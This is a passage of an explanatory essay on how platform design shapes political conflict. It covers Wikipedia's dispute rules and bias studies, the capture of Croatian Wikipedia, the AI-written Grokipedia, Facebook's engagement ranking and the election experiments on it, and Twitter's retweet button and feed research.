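Wikipedia's readers all see the same copy of an article, so an editor who deletes a false sentence removes it for every later reader. Nobody can do this for a false message on WhatsApp, which exists as thousands of separate copies. Wikipedia is also among the ten most visited websites in the world, so a small audience cannot explain its record, as it can Usenet's.

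### One article for every reader

Each language edition has one article on a subject, and everyone who opens it sees the same text. Volunteers write the articles, and almost anyone can change them. The software keeps every version in a public history, so any editor can undo a change by restoring an earlier version, which Wikipedians call reverting. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about the text.

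Two rules decide most of these arguments. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, by Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, describes the neutral-point-of-view rule as requiring articles to be free of editorial bias and to include all significant views that reliable sources report. The verifiability rule requires that readers can check a claim against a published source, so editors have to leave out facts they are certain of but cannot cite. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can block accounts and protect pages, which restricts who may edit them.

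The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, runs Wikipedia and pays for it mainly with donations. Since October 2021 it has also sold a service that delivers Wikipedia's content to large technology companies, according to Wikipedia's article on the foundation. The site carries no advertising, so the foundation earns nothing extra when a reader stays longer. It still wants people to keep visiting, because readers are the ones who donate, but it has no personal feed to adjust for that purpose.

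### How editors settle a disputed sentence

Suppose an editor adds "The death tax forces families to sell their farms" to an article on American taxes, using opponents' name for the estate tax. A second editor reverts the change, and the first restores it. Other editors notice both edits in the article's history, and the argument moves to the talk page. The second editor objects to "death tax" under the neutrality rule and asks for a source for the claim about farms. The first finds an economist who makes the claim, and a third editor finds one who disputes it. The passage will probably end up longer, using the tax's legal name, mentioning what opponents call it and attributing each claim to the people who make it. If the two editors keep reverting each other instead, an administrator can restrict who can edit the page or block them.

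Wikipedia editors can settle a dispute without changing their minds. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) cites a dispute over gun control in which neither side persuaded the other, but they agreed on wording for each point of view. Maintaining articles takes a lot of unpaid work. The leading editor of Hillary Clinton's article estimated that protecting it from vandals took 15 hours a week.

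### Slant in political articles

Greenstein and Zhu compared Wikipedia with the expert-written *Encyclopædia Britannica*. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics, using the versions from 8 June 2012, and searched them for 1,000 phrases associated with one party, such as "death tax". They gave each article a slant score, negative if its wording leaned Democratic and positive if it leaned Republican. They measured bias as the size of this score, ignoring its sign. Two articles scoring −0.2 and +0.2 therefore have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.2.

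Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, Wikipedia more so, and Wikipedia's articles were also more biased. Much of the difference came from length. The average article had 4,113 words in Wikipedia and 1,778 in Britannica, and longer articles have more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased.

Revision reduced bias, but slowly. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a 0.01 fall in bias, while doubling an article's length was associated with a 0.02 rise. Heavily revised articles were about as neutral as Britannica's, but the average article in the sample, with 1,924 revisions, had not been revised enough to match them. In an earlier paper, Greenstein and Zhu found that most articles change only mildly from their initial slant. The bias scores measure wording, not accuracy, so an article with perfectly balanced phrasing can still be wrong.

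Articles can become more neutral because editors moderate their views or because the most partisan editors contribute less. *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, a study of contributors to articles on American politics, attributes 80 to 90 percent of the moderation to changes in who contributes. Contributors tended to work on articles that slanted against their own views, much as the regulars in Usenet's political groups sought out opponents. Encounters with extreme opponents seem to have led some people to contribute less and others to moderate their views. Wikipedia therefore makes its articles more moderate mostly without changing its editors' views, and partisans who stop editing can still argue elsewhere.

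### Politically mixed teams

Shi and colleagues asked whether political disagreement among an article's editors improves it. They estimated the politics of 605,359 editors on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text each had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. They measured the polarization of each article's editors as the variance of their scores, which is high when the group includes committed editors from both sides. A program then rated the quality of about 232,000 articles on politics, social issues and science on a six-grade scale.

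More polarized teams had better articles. An increase of one unit in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57 for political articles, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. But one unit is the whole possible range, because polarization is measured as variance, which cannot exceed 1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of that size raises the odds of a higher grade by about 12 percent for political articles (18.57 to the power 0.04 is about 1.12) and about 3 percent for the other two subjects.

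The talk pages suggest a reason. Polarized teams argued more, but about fewer topics and less bitterly, and they cited Wikipedia's rules more often. Editors who tried alone to correct articles controlled by a like-minded group described more acrimonious disputes, which often ended in bans.

Shi and colleagues did not assign anyone to a team, so the people who stay in mixed teams may be better at cooperating. The researchers think this selection is limited because Wikipedia has only one article on each subject and no serious competitor, so anyone who wants to influence what the public reads about climate change has to work with opponents. The political scores are also rough. Their correlation with party identification was only 0.35 among the 28 Americans whose survey answers the researchers could use. Like Greenstein and Zhu, Shi and colleagues measured articles, so neither study shows whether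 Wikipedia affects its readers' hostility towards the other party.

### The capture of the Croatian edition

The same design failed for about a decade on Croatian Wikipedia. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right falsehoods. One example is its article on Jasenovac, a camp where the Ustaše, the Croatian fascists who ruled under Nazi protection during the Second World War, murdered prisoners. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known denialists the same weight as historians' figures.

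An anonymous outside expert's assessment, published by the Wikimedia Foundation in June 2021, called the case "project capture", by analogy with the capture of a state by private interests. The group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to a passage quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. Its leader ran many fake accounts. Smallbones's *Croatian Wikipedia* (2021), a report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, notes that editors had complained since about 2007, but other Wikipedians did not ban the leader from all editions until November 2020. A foundation official admitted to Smallbones that the foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

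The assessment traced the problem partly to 2003, when Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions began to split from a shared Serbo-Croatian one, although their speakers can understand each other. Editors then sorted themselves by viewpoint, and the Croatian edition lost the opponents who would have challenged nationalist claims. The expert recommended that the communities choose administrators jointly and consider reunification.

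Kharazian and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because the Serbian edition came out of the same split and faced similar nationalist pressure, yet largely escaped. They interviewed 15 people, including editors of both editions and volunteers and staff who work across Wikipedia, and found that the two communities had distributed power differently.

| | Croatian edition | Serbian edition |
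|---|---|---|
| Active editors per month since 2016 | 181 | 318 |
| Devices used for reading per month | 4 million | 4 million |
| Early route to becoming an administrator | Friendship with the ruling group | A month of editing |
| Procedure for removing administrators | None in June 2021 | Vote by established editors |
| Written policy on blocking | None, only a proposal, in October 2022 | Detailed |

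On Wikipedia, editors called bureaucrats appoint administrators, and for a time the Croatian edition had practically only one active bureaucrat, who belonged to the group. Another member installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can see the technical data that exposes fake accounts. One checkuser later fabricated data to protect himself. The group agreed on decisions in private chats and blocked critics, including one editor whom it accused of hate speech after the editor had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. The people making bad edits now controlled every protection Wikipedia offers against them, such as reverting and page protection.

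The English edition has written procedures for overturning an administrator's decision and for removing an administrator, and its policy forbids blocking as a punishment. It also has far more editors than the Croatian edition, so a clique would struggle to drive out everyone who might object. One interviewee, who had handled several misconduct cases, thought cliques pose little risk to mature editions because other people already hold power there. The Croatian group took over while its edition was still young.

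This is a small study of one captured edition, and The Signpost (2024) pointed out that the researchers speak none of the local languages fluently and interviewed people in English. But Kharazian and colleagues also list reports of similar trouble in the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. In the Azerbaijani case, editors complained of distorted articles about the Armenian genocide, the subject of the Usenet flood of the early 1990s. Usenet readers could hide those messages or move to a moderated group, but a Croatian reader who looked up Jasenovac got a single article, so whoever controlled it controlled what everyone read. It is unknown how many readers believed it.

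### Political pressure and an AI-written rival

American conservatives have long accused Wikipedia's English edition of favouring the left. In August 2025 two Republicans in the House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation demanding information for an inquiry into bias. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025), which is openly hostile to the inquiry, treats the letter as a threat to editors' anonymity and argues that Congress has no authority over a private site's editorial decisions. In Europe, the pressure comes from regulation, as Wikipedia counts as a "very large online platform" under the European Union's Digital Services Act. *Critical legal analysis of the application of European election disinformation regulation* (Fahy, Trogrlić and van Hoboken, 2025) examines how rules on election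 disinformation apply to a site that its own community governs.

In June 2026 Wikipedia blocked Larry Sanger, one of its two founders, who had been campaigning to change its rules on bias (Twin Cities News Talk, *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign*, 2026). Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, argued on Techdirt that Sanger was allowed to make his proposals but broke rules on fair discussion by trying to recruit followers to push them through. A rule against outside recruitment makes sense after the Croatian case, where a group that organized elsewhere took over an edition, but it also makes it harder for people who think the editors are biased to change who edits. The comparison with Britannica supports a mild version of the conservative complaint, but its data are from 2012 and cannot settle an argument about Wikipedia today.

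Elon Musk responded to Wikipedia's alleged bias with a competitor, Grokipedia, which his company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their sources, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), and readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit directly. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the articles examined came largely from Wikipedia, with an average similarity of 90 percent. Grokipedia's other articles were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. Across the site, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither.

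Someone who distrusts Wikipedia's editors will also distrust their list of bad sources. Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite twice as many sources, so they have more chances to include a bad one. But a higher share of Grokipedia's sources were unreliable, and the Stormfront citations don't depend on anyone's list.

Grokipedia keeps Wikipedia's single shared article but doesn't require people to agree on its content. Its main political effect may be on Wikipedia. Shi and colleagues argued that opponents cooperate there because they have nowhere else to go, and a rival encyclopedia gives them an alternative. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) provides an early sign of separation. It compared who edited the same pages on the two sites after Grokipedia added an editing feature and found a correlation of only 0.18, though the data cover a short period just after the feature appeared.

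### Whether an encyclopedia is calm by nature

Wikipedia might have stayed fairly calm under almost any design. People open an encyclopedia to look something up, but they often go on a social network to talk to other people, sometimes about politics. Most of Wikipedia's visitors only read, and they cannot reply to one another or build a following. The people who edit have chosen to spend their spare time checking sources. If Wikipedia would have been calm anyway, its record is weak evidence about the effects of engagement ranking or advertising.

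This objection is partly right, but an encyclopedia's purpose does not prevent conflict. Shi and colleagues note that most of the contentious articles on English Wikipedia have needed protection at some point. An early Serbian article on the 1995 massacre of Bosniaks at Srebrenica played down the killings, and editors then repeatedly reverted one another's changes to it. The Croatian and Serbian editions had the same purpose and software, and closely related languages, yet the Croatian edition published propaganda for a decade. Purpose alone cannot explain why some editions stay reliable, and the rules about who holds power probably matter a great deal.

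That comparison can't isolate the effects of ranking or advertising, because neither edition had them. It also concerns falsehoods in articles, and a social network can raise hostility between parties without spreading any falsehood. Wikipedia shows that a service can reach a huge audience without ranking or advertising, but we can't infer from it how Facebook would have turned out without them. Wikipedia's way of settling disputes would also be hard to copy, because opponents there have to share a single text, while nobody has to agree with an opponent before posting on Facebook. The closest equivalent for a social network is a feed that rewards posts that opposing camps both approve of.

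## Facebook: engagement ranking paid for by advertising

A post can succeed on Facebook by drawing reactions of any kind, whereas a sentence survives on Wikipedia only if editors from the other side can tolerate it. The evidence about Facebook's political effects is the richest of the cases so far, but it seems to conflict. Studies of violence in Germany and Myanmar suggest serious harm, while experiments on tens of thousands of Americans found that adjusting the feed, or leaving Facebook for weeks, barely changed their politics.

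### How Facebook acquired the four features

When Facebook opened in 2004, students had to visit their friends' profile pages one at a time to see what was new. The News Feed, introduced in September 2006, collected these updates into one list on the home page. Hundreds of thousands of users joined a group to protest it, and the feed helped the protest grow by showing people which of their friends had joined.

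The Like button followed in February 2009. Users could now react to a post with one click, which gave Facebook much more data on their preferences than comments alone. In 2010 its engineers described the formula that ordered the feed, known as EdgeRank. They called each interaction with a post an edge and multiplied three numbers to score it:

edge score = affinity × weight × time decay

Affinity measures how often the reader interacts with the person who made the edge, weight depends on the type of interaction, and time decay shrinks as the interaction gets older. Multiplying these three factors gives the value of each edge, and a post's score is the sum of those values. Suppose a comment has a weight of 4, a like has a weight of 1, and both are recent enough to have a decay of 1. A comment from a close friend with an affinity of 0.8 adds 3.2 to the score, while a like from an acquaintance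 with an affinity of 0.1 adds 0.1.

Over the next few years Facebook replaced these simple rules with machine-learned models that estimate how likely each user is to like, comment on or share each post. By 2013 the company said its system used about 100,000 factors. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in October 2012, and a month later it added a share button to its phone app, so users could pass on a post in seconds.

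Facebook began putting ads in its phone feed in 2012. Before its stock market listing that May, it told investors that it earned no meaningful revenue from phones. Its website showed ads in a column beside the feed, but phone screens had no room for one, so the company put ads between posts. By the end of 2013, phones brought in more than half of its advertising revenue. The further users scrolled, the more ads Facebook could show them. In 2020, advertising supplied about 98 percent of the company's revenue.

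### The points for comments and anger

By late 2017 engagement was falling, according to internal documents described in CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. That December, staff planned to rebuild the ranking around a measure called "meaningful social interactions", and Facebook introduced it in early 2018. CNN lists the points for the first half of that year:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
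| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than how.

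The points change the order of the two posts used earlier to illustrate ranking. The holiday photo had a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, and the attack on a politician had a 5 percent chance of each. If every comment is significant, the photo scores 0.50 (0.20 + 0.01 × 30) and the attack scores 1.55. But if the photo's interactions would be with friends and the attack's with strangers, the photo keeps its full score and the attack's falls to 0.47. The formula strongly favoured arguments, but mainly those between people who knew each other.

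Nieman Lab (2021) summarizes a 2019 internal report that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. Angry reactions dominated many pages, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher.

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016 and later gave each five times the value of a like, according to Merrill and Oremus's Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the Post of misleading readers about the weights. The Post's headline does leave out that "love" also earned five points, so Facebook was rewarding strong feeling in general. Merrill and Oremus report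 that after Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active as before.

The technology site Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* connects the weights to revenue, since people who react emotionally often stay longer and see more ads. Publicly, however, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted in January 2018 that people would spend less time on the service, and said that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. The two accounts are compatible, because an advertising business needs people to return next year as well as to stay longer today, and people tend to return if their friends reply to them. A subscription service also benefits when people return, but it does not earn more from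 each extra visit. The 2020 change to angry reactions suggests that at least one harmful weight did not help keep people active.

The formula also affected the people who wrote the posts. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, had emailed Facebook to blame the 2018 change for which of its posts succeeded. A BuzzFeed list of remarks that white people supposedly make had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing it or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. The newspaper also described an internal report on Poland, in which one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. BuzzFeed and the party both had reasons to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed depended on it for readers and a party would rather not take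 responsibility for its own tone. But they described the same incentive independently, and the formula's point system explains it.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

The strongest evidence that Facebook contributed to violence comes from *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), which examined anti-refugee incidents in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. An earlier version of the paper covered 3,335 incidents, according to WTXL, a Florida television station. Müller and Schwarz measured hostility each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party opposed to immigration. When hostile posting increased, attacks rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use than in similar towns with light use.

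The link between posts and attacks disappeared during outages of Facebook or the internet, which suggests that differences between towns do not explain it. Towns with many Facebook users might be younger or more right-wing, and might react more strongly to whatever had prompted the AfD to post. But a town's age and politics do not change in a week when its connection fails, so if they explained the attacks, the link should have survived the outage. The link was also weaker when other news competed for attention, and posts on other subjects did not predict attacks.

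The study has weaknesses. Facebook does not publish its use by town, so the researchers estimated it from users who gave their location and followed particular pages, including the AfD's. Internet outages cut off WhatsApp and news websites as well as Facebook. Attackers might also have waited for an outage to end, in which case Facebook would have changed the timing of attacks more than their number. Still, the outages make it hard to explain the pattern by differences between towns alone. The study provides little evidence on engagement ranking, because people who follow a party's page could also see its posts in a chronological feed.

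### Myanmar and the recommended groups

Few people in Myanmar used the internet until cheap phones and SIM cards arrived around 2014, and many of those who then came online used little besides Facebook. In August 2017 the army began an operation against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that killed thousands and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Facebook commissioned its own review from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, and in November 2018 accepted the review's conclusion that the company had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence.

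Both inquiries relied on interviews, documents and the Facebook posts. They are good evidence that incitement spread on Facebook, but neither had a comparison like the German outages, so they cannot show how many more people would have survived without Facebook. The UN mission called for an independent examination of how far the posts had led to violence. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and it planned the 2017 operation. Its officers built an audience through Facebook pages that posed as fan sites for pop stars, a method that depends more on scale than on ranking.

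Facebook's own researchers found a more direct connection between its software and extremism. In May 2020 the Wall Street Journal described an internal presentation from 2016 about political groups in Germany. According to the presentation, 64 percent of the people who joined extremist groups did so because of the company's recommendation tools, such as "Groups You Should Join". Some of them might have found the groups anyway by searching, and the figure does not show whether membership changed their views. But Facebook was suggesting these groups to people, which is a more active role than carrying messages as Usenet's computers did. The company stopped recommending political groups to Americans before the 2020 election and later made the change permanent.

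### Experiments on American users

The experiments either changed what randomly chosen people saw on the platform or paid them to leave it. Outside academics and Facebook's parent company, Meta, ran the largest ones together around the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes several of them.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave people a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports the effects of removing reshared posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and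 Instagram*, 2026). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues also paid people to deactivate their accounts (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024), as some of the same researchers had done before the 2018 congressional elections.

| Change | Facebook users | Length | What users saw | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation, 2018 | 2,897 | 4 weeks | No Facebook | Affective polarization down 0.06 standard deviations (not significant); division over policy down 0.10 |
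| Chronological feed, 2020 | About 23,000 | 3 months | Share from untrustworthy sources up by more than two-thirds; uncivil posts down by almost half | No significant change |
| No reshares, 2020 | About 23,000 | 3 months | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarization |
| Fewer like-minded sources, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | Like-minded posts down from 53.7 to 36.2 percent | No measurable change |
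| No political ads, 2020 | 36,906 | 6 weeks | Political ads down from 23 a week to none | No detectable change |
| Deactivation, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks, against 1 for the control group | Facebook use on about 83 percent fewer days | Affective polarization down 0.031 (not significant) |

The chronological feed made Facebook less rude but also less reliable, so its effects on content pulled in opposite directions. It also shows why a company funded by advertising would keep the ranked feed. Participants with the ordinary feed spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37 percent more, which is about a fifth less time. (Iyer's summary mistakenly gives the reduction as 73 percent.)

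Removing reshared posts reduced participants' news knowledge, though it is uncertain whether this would hold for all users. Those posts had brought them accurate political news as well as falsehoods. The experiments with WhatsApp found the same trade-off.

The experiment on like-minded sources reduced the like-minded posts people saw on a typical day by more than a third, from 143 out of 267 posts in the control group to 92 out of 255 in the treated group. But treated participants were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, and only part of the freed space went to posts from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on their eight main measures. They also made 272 comparisons to test whether particular kinds of user reacted differently, and found no significant differences.

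The advertising experiment by Allcott and colleagues tested campaign persuasion, not the effect of funding Facebook through advertising. It replaced political ads with other ads, so Facebook's funding and any incentive to rank posts by engagement stayed the same. Campaigns mostly showed ads to their own supporters, and the most common purpose of presidential ads was to ask for donations. Removing political ads for six weeks changed affective polarization by no more than 0.043 standard deviations.

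Deactivation is the broadest test because it removes the whole service. In 2020, it made people slightly worse at telling real recent events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. It may also have made them better at rejecting false stories, including the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots were cast, but the improvement was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Voter turnout and confidence in the election hardly changed. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, also found that people who left Facebook knew less about the news and felt slightly better.

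Allcott and colleagues describe the effect on polarization as close to zero, with plausible values ranging from no change to a fall of 0.062 standard deviations. They also cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Their central estimate, a fall of 0.031, would therefore undo about a year and a half of growth, and the largest plausible fall would undo about three years. Stray and colleagues, who altered feeds around the 2024 election, found a fall of 0.027 and treated it as a success. They found no significant effect on support for partisan violence. The two polarization estimates are almost the same size, and the teams describe them differently partly because of statistical significance and partly because of what each team hoped to find out.

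### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook changed its ordinary feed during the 2020 experiments. Around election day it introduced 63 temporary changes, which staff called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so its control group received a feed that Facebook had altered partway through. The published paper on the experiment did not report the measures.

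In a separate Meta dataset of views of news links, the critics found that the share from untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed showed 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the measures caused the entire 24 percent fall and it lasted throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have shown only about 22 percent less (0.591 ÷ 0.76 is about 0.78). The true figure is probably between 22 and 41 percent, because the measures began about halfway through. The two datasets also define untrustworthy sources differently, so this calculation is rough.

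Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper warned its results might differ under another ranking system, but they respond that this general warning did not tell readers the control condition itself had changed during the experiment. *Science* agreed that readers needed more context and published an editorial alongside the criticism in September 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from falsehoods. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the critics reanalysed what people saw and had no new data on what they thought.

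The same problem affects a newer experiment from the collaboration. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods by about 70 percent and found no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of them. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the data scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu urges caution because the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and the feed already had less untrustworthy content than usual. He adds that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, so falsehoods they missed stayed in the feed.

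A small group of users also saw far more content from untrustworthy sources than the average user did. These sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, but roughly 60 percent of the political and social posts from pages and groups seen by the most exposed 2.5 percent. That group is nearly six million of the 231 million American accounts, enough for a serious political movement. The estimates for heavy users were less precise than the others.

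Nobody can repeat the experiments to settle the matter. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, argues that Facebook and Instagram have changed too much since 2020 for the results to apply easily to them today. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025, so the list of sources that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues relied on no longer exists there in the same form.

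### How both sets of findings can be true

The German study counted attacks, while the American experiments measured attitudes. Attacks, like the mob killings in India, are too rare for experiments of this size to detect a change in them. Germany had about one recorded attack for every 24,000 people over two years. Average hostility could stay the same even if a few already hostile people found encouragement, a target or others who shared their views.

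The experiments were also short, and their participants had used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use, and that reducing like-minded posts may not reverse the effects of increasing them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that introducing the ranked feed shifted political opinion in an experiment on X. If the effects of exposure last after it ends, removing it for three months would show little.

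Facebook's effect also depends on the country. An American who left Facebook in October 2020 still heard about the election from television, radio and relatives. In Myanmar, people often had no other source to contradict a rumour, and Facebook employed few people who could read Burmese. In a small 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found that people who stopped using Facebook became less favourable towards other ethnic groups, perhaps because their acquaintances offline were less mixed than those online. This suggests that using Facebook less does not always reduce hostility.

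Finally, ranking may have changed what publishers and politicians posted, which would affect all users and so wouldn't show up in comparisons between them. People in the chronological-feed experiment still saw posts by news organizations that had spent more than two years learning which posts the 2018 formula ranked highly. Iyer notes that their friends were also still choosing what to share from the ranked feed. If the Polish party's account is right, its negative campaign reached even voters who had never opened Facebook.

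Measuring such effects would require changing the feed for everyone in some countries and not in others. Facebook came close in November 2020, when it applied its emergency measures to the whole American service at once, but the exact timing and effects of most of them are not public. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said that Facebook withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

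## Twitter and X: one-click reposting and experiments on the feed

Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X in 2023, carries short public messages. Anyone can follow a public account without asking permission, so messages reach strangers more easily than posts shared between Facebook friends. The Facebook experiments mostly removed features that people had used for years. Twitter users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test switching ranking on as well as off. Researchers have also rearranged the feed with browser extensions, without the company's help.

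### The retweet button

In Twitter's early years, users reposted someone else's message by copying the text into a new message and typing "RT" and the author's name. In 2009 Twitter hired Chris Wetherell, a developer who had built a news-reading tool at Google, to lead the team that replaced this process with a button. Wetherell described the work ten years later in BuzzFeed News' *How the Retweet Ruined the Internet*.

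The button made sharing easier in a network where each share already had a large audience. A WhatsApp user chooses who receives a forwarded message, but a retweet goes to all of a person's followers. If each retweet reaches 200 people, a message keeps spreading when more than one in 200 of them pass it on. Suppose that 0.4 percent would copy and paste it, but 0.6 percent would press a button. The button then raises the reproduction number from 0.8 to 1.2, and a message that would have died out spreads widely.

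Wetherell expected the retweet button to help people from underrepresented groups, and the team talked about earthquakes, where fast news is useful. The question of what people would share came up only two or three times. Wetherell began to worry in 2014 during Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Participants could spread a false picture of a woman faster than she could respond to it. He compared releasing the button to handing a four-year-old a loaded weapon. The technologist Andy Baio collected 316,669 tweets about the campaign over 72 hours and found that 69 percent were retweets.

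The BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'* reports Wetherell's view that nobody at Twitter had anticipated how the button would change people's behaviour. He was looking back after seeing how things had turned out, so hindsight bias may have affected his recollection. The other evidence is also thin. Baio's figure isn't compared with ordinary conversations on Twitter, and harassers could have copied and pasted instead. BuzzFeed News describes Twitter as mostly friendly before the button but offers no measurements.

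Wetherell also thought that advertisers would spend less on a platform without retweets, because sharing gives a paid message extra viewers for free. He did not want to abolish the button, because he thought people would then pay users with large followings to spread their messages. He proposed suspending the button for groups of users who regularly amplify abuse, and BuzzFeed News suggested a cap on how often people can retweet a message.

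### Early findings on what spread

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) tracked about 126,000 stories shared by about three million people on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds at about the same rate, so they did not explain the gap. Twitter did not rank its main feed by default until 2016, which suggests that people's own choices gave falsehoods much of their advantage.

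*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each extra word that expressed both a moral judgement and an emotion was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that attempts to replicate the finding had mixed results, and that such studies did not account for whom users had chosen to follow, so people who like angry messages may have followed angry accounts.

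Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden reported in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that hostility towards the other political side predicted how widely posts spread on both Facebook and Twitter. According to *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, Zimmerman and colleagues found that people tend to retweet members of their own side who are relatively extreme. Retweets therefore give moderate users a distorted sample of their own party as well as of the other.

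When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of nearly two million accounts on the chronological one. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used that group to measure how much ranking increased the reach of tweets by politicians in seven countries. In six of the seven, ranking increased the reach of mainstream right-wing parties more than that of mainstream left-wing ones. The researchers found no sign that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones.

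### What users saw and what they wanted

By April 2023, Twitter's ranking system combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and whether the user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues did an outside audit of what the system selected. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

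The ranked feed's tweets were both more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Its political tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. After reading a tweet from the ranked feed, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. Both sets of tweets reflected the same choices about whom to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the difference.

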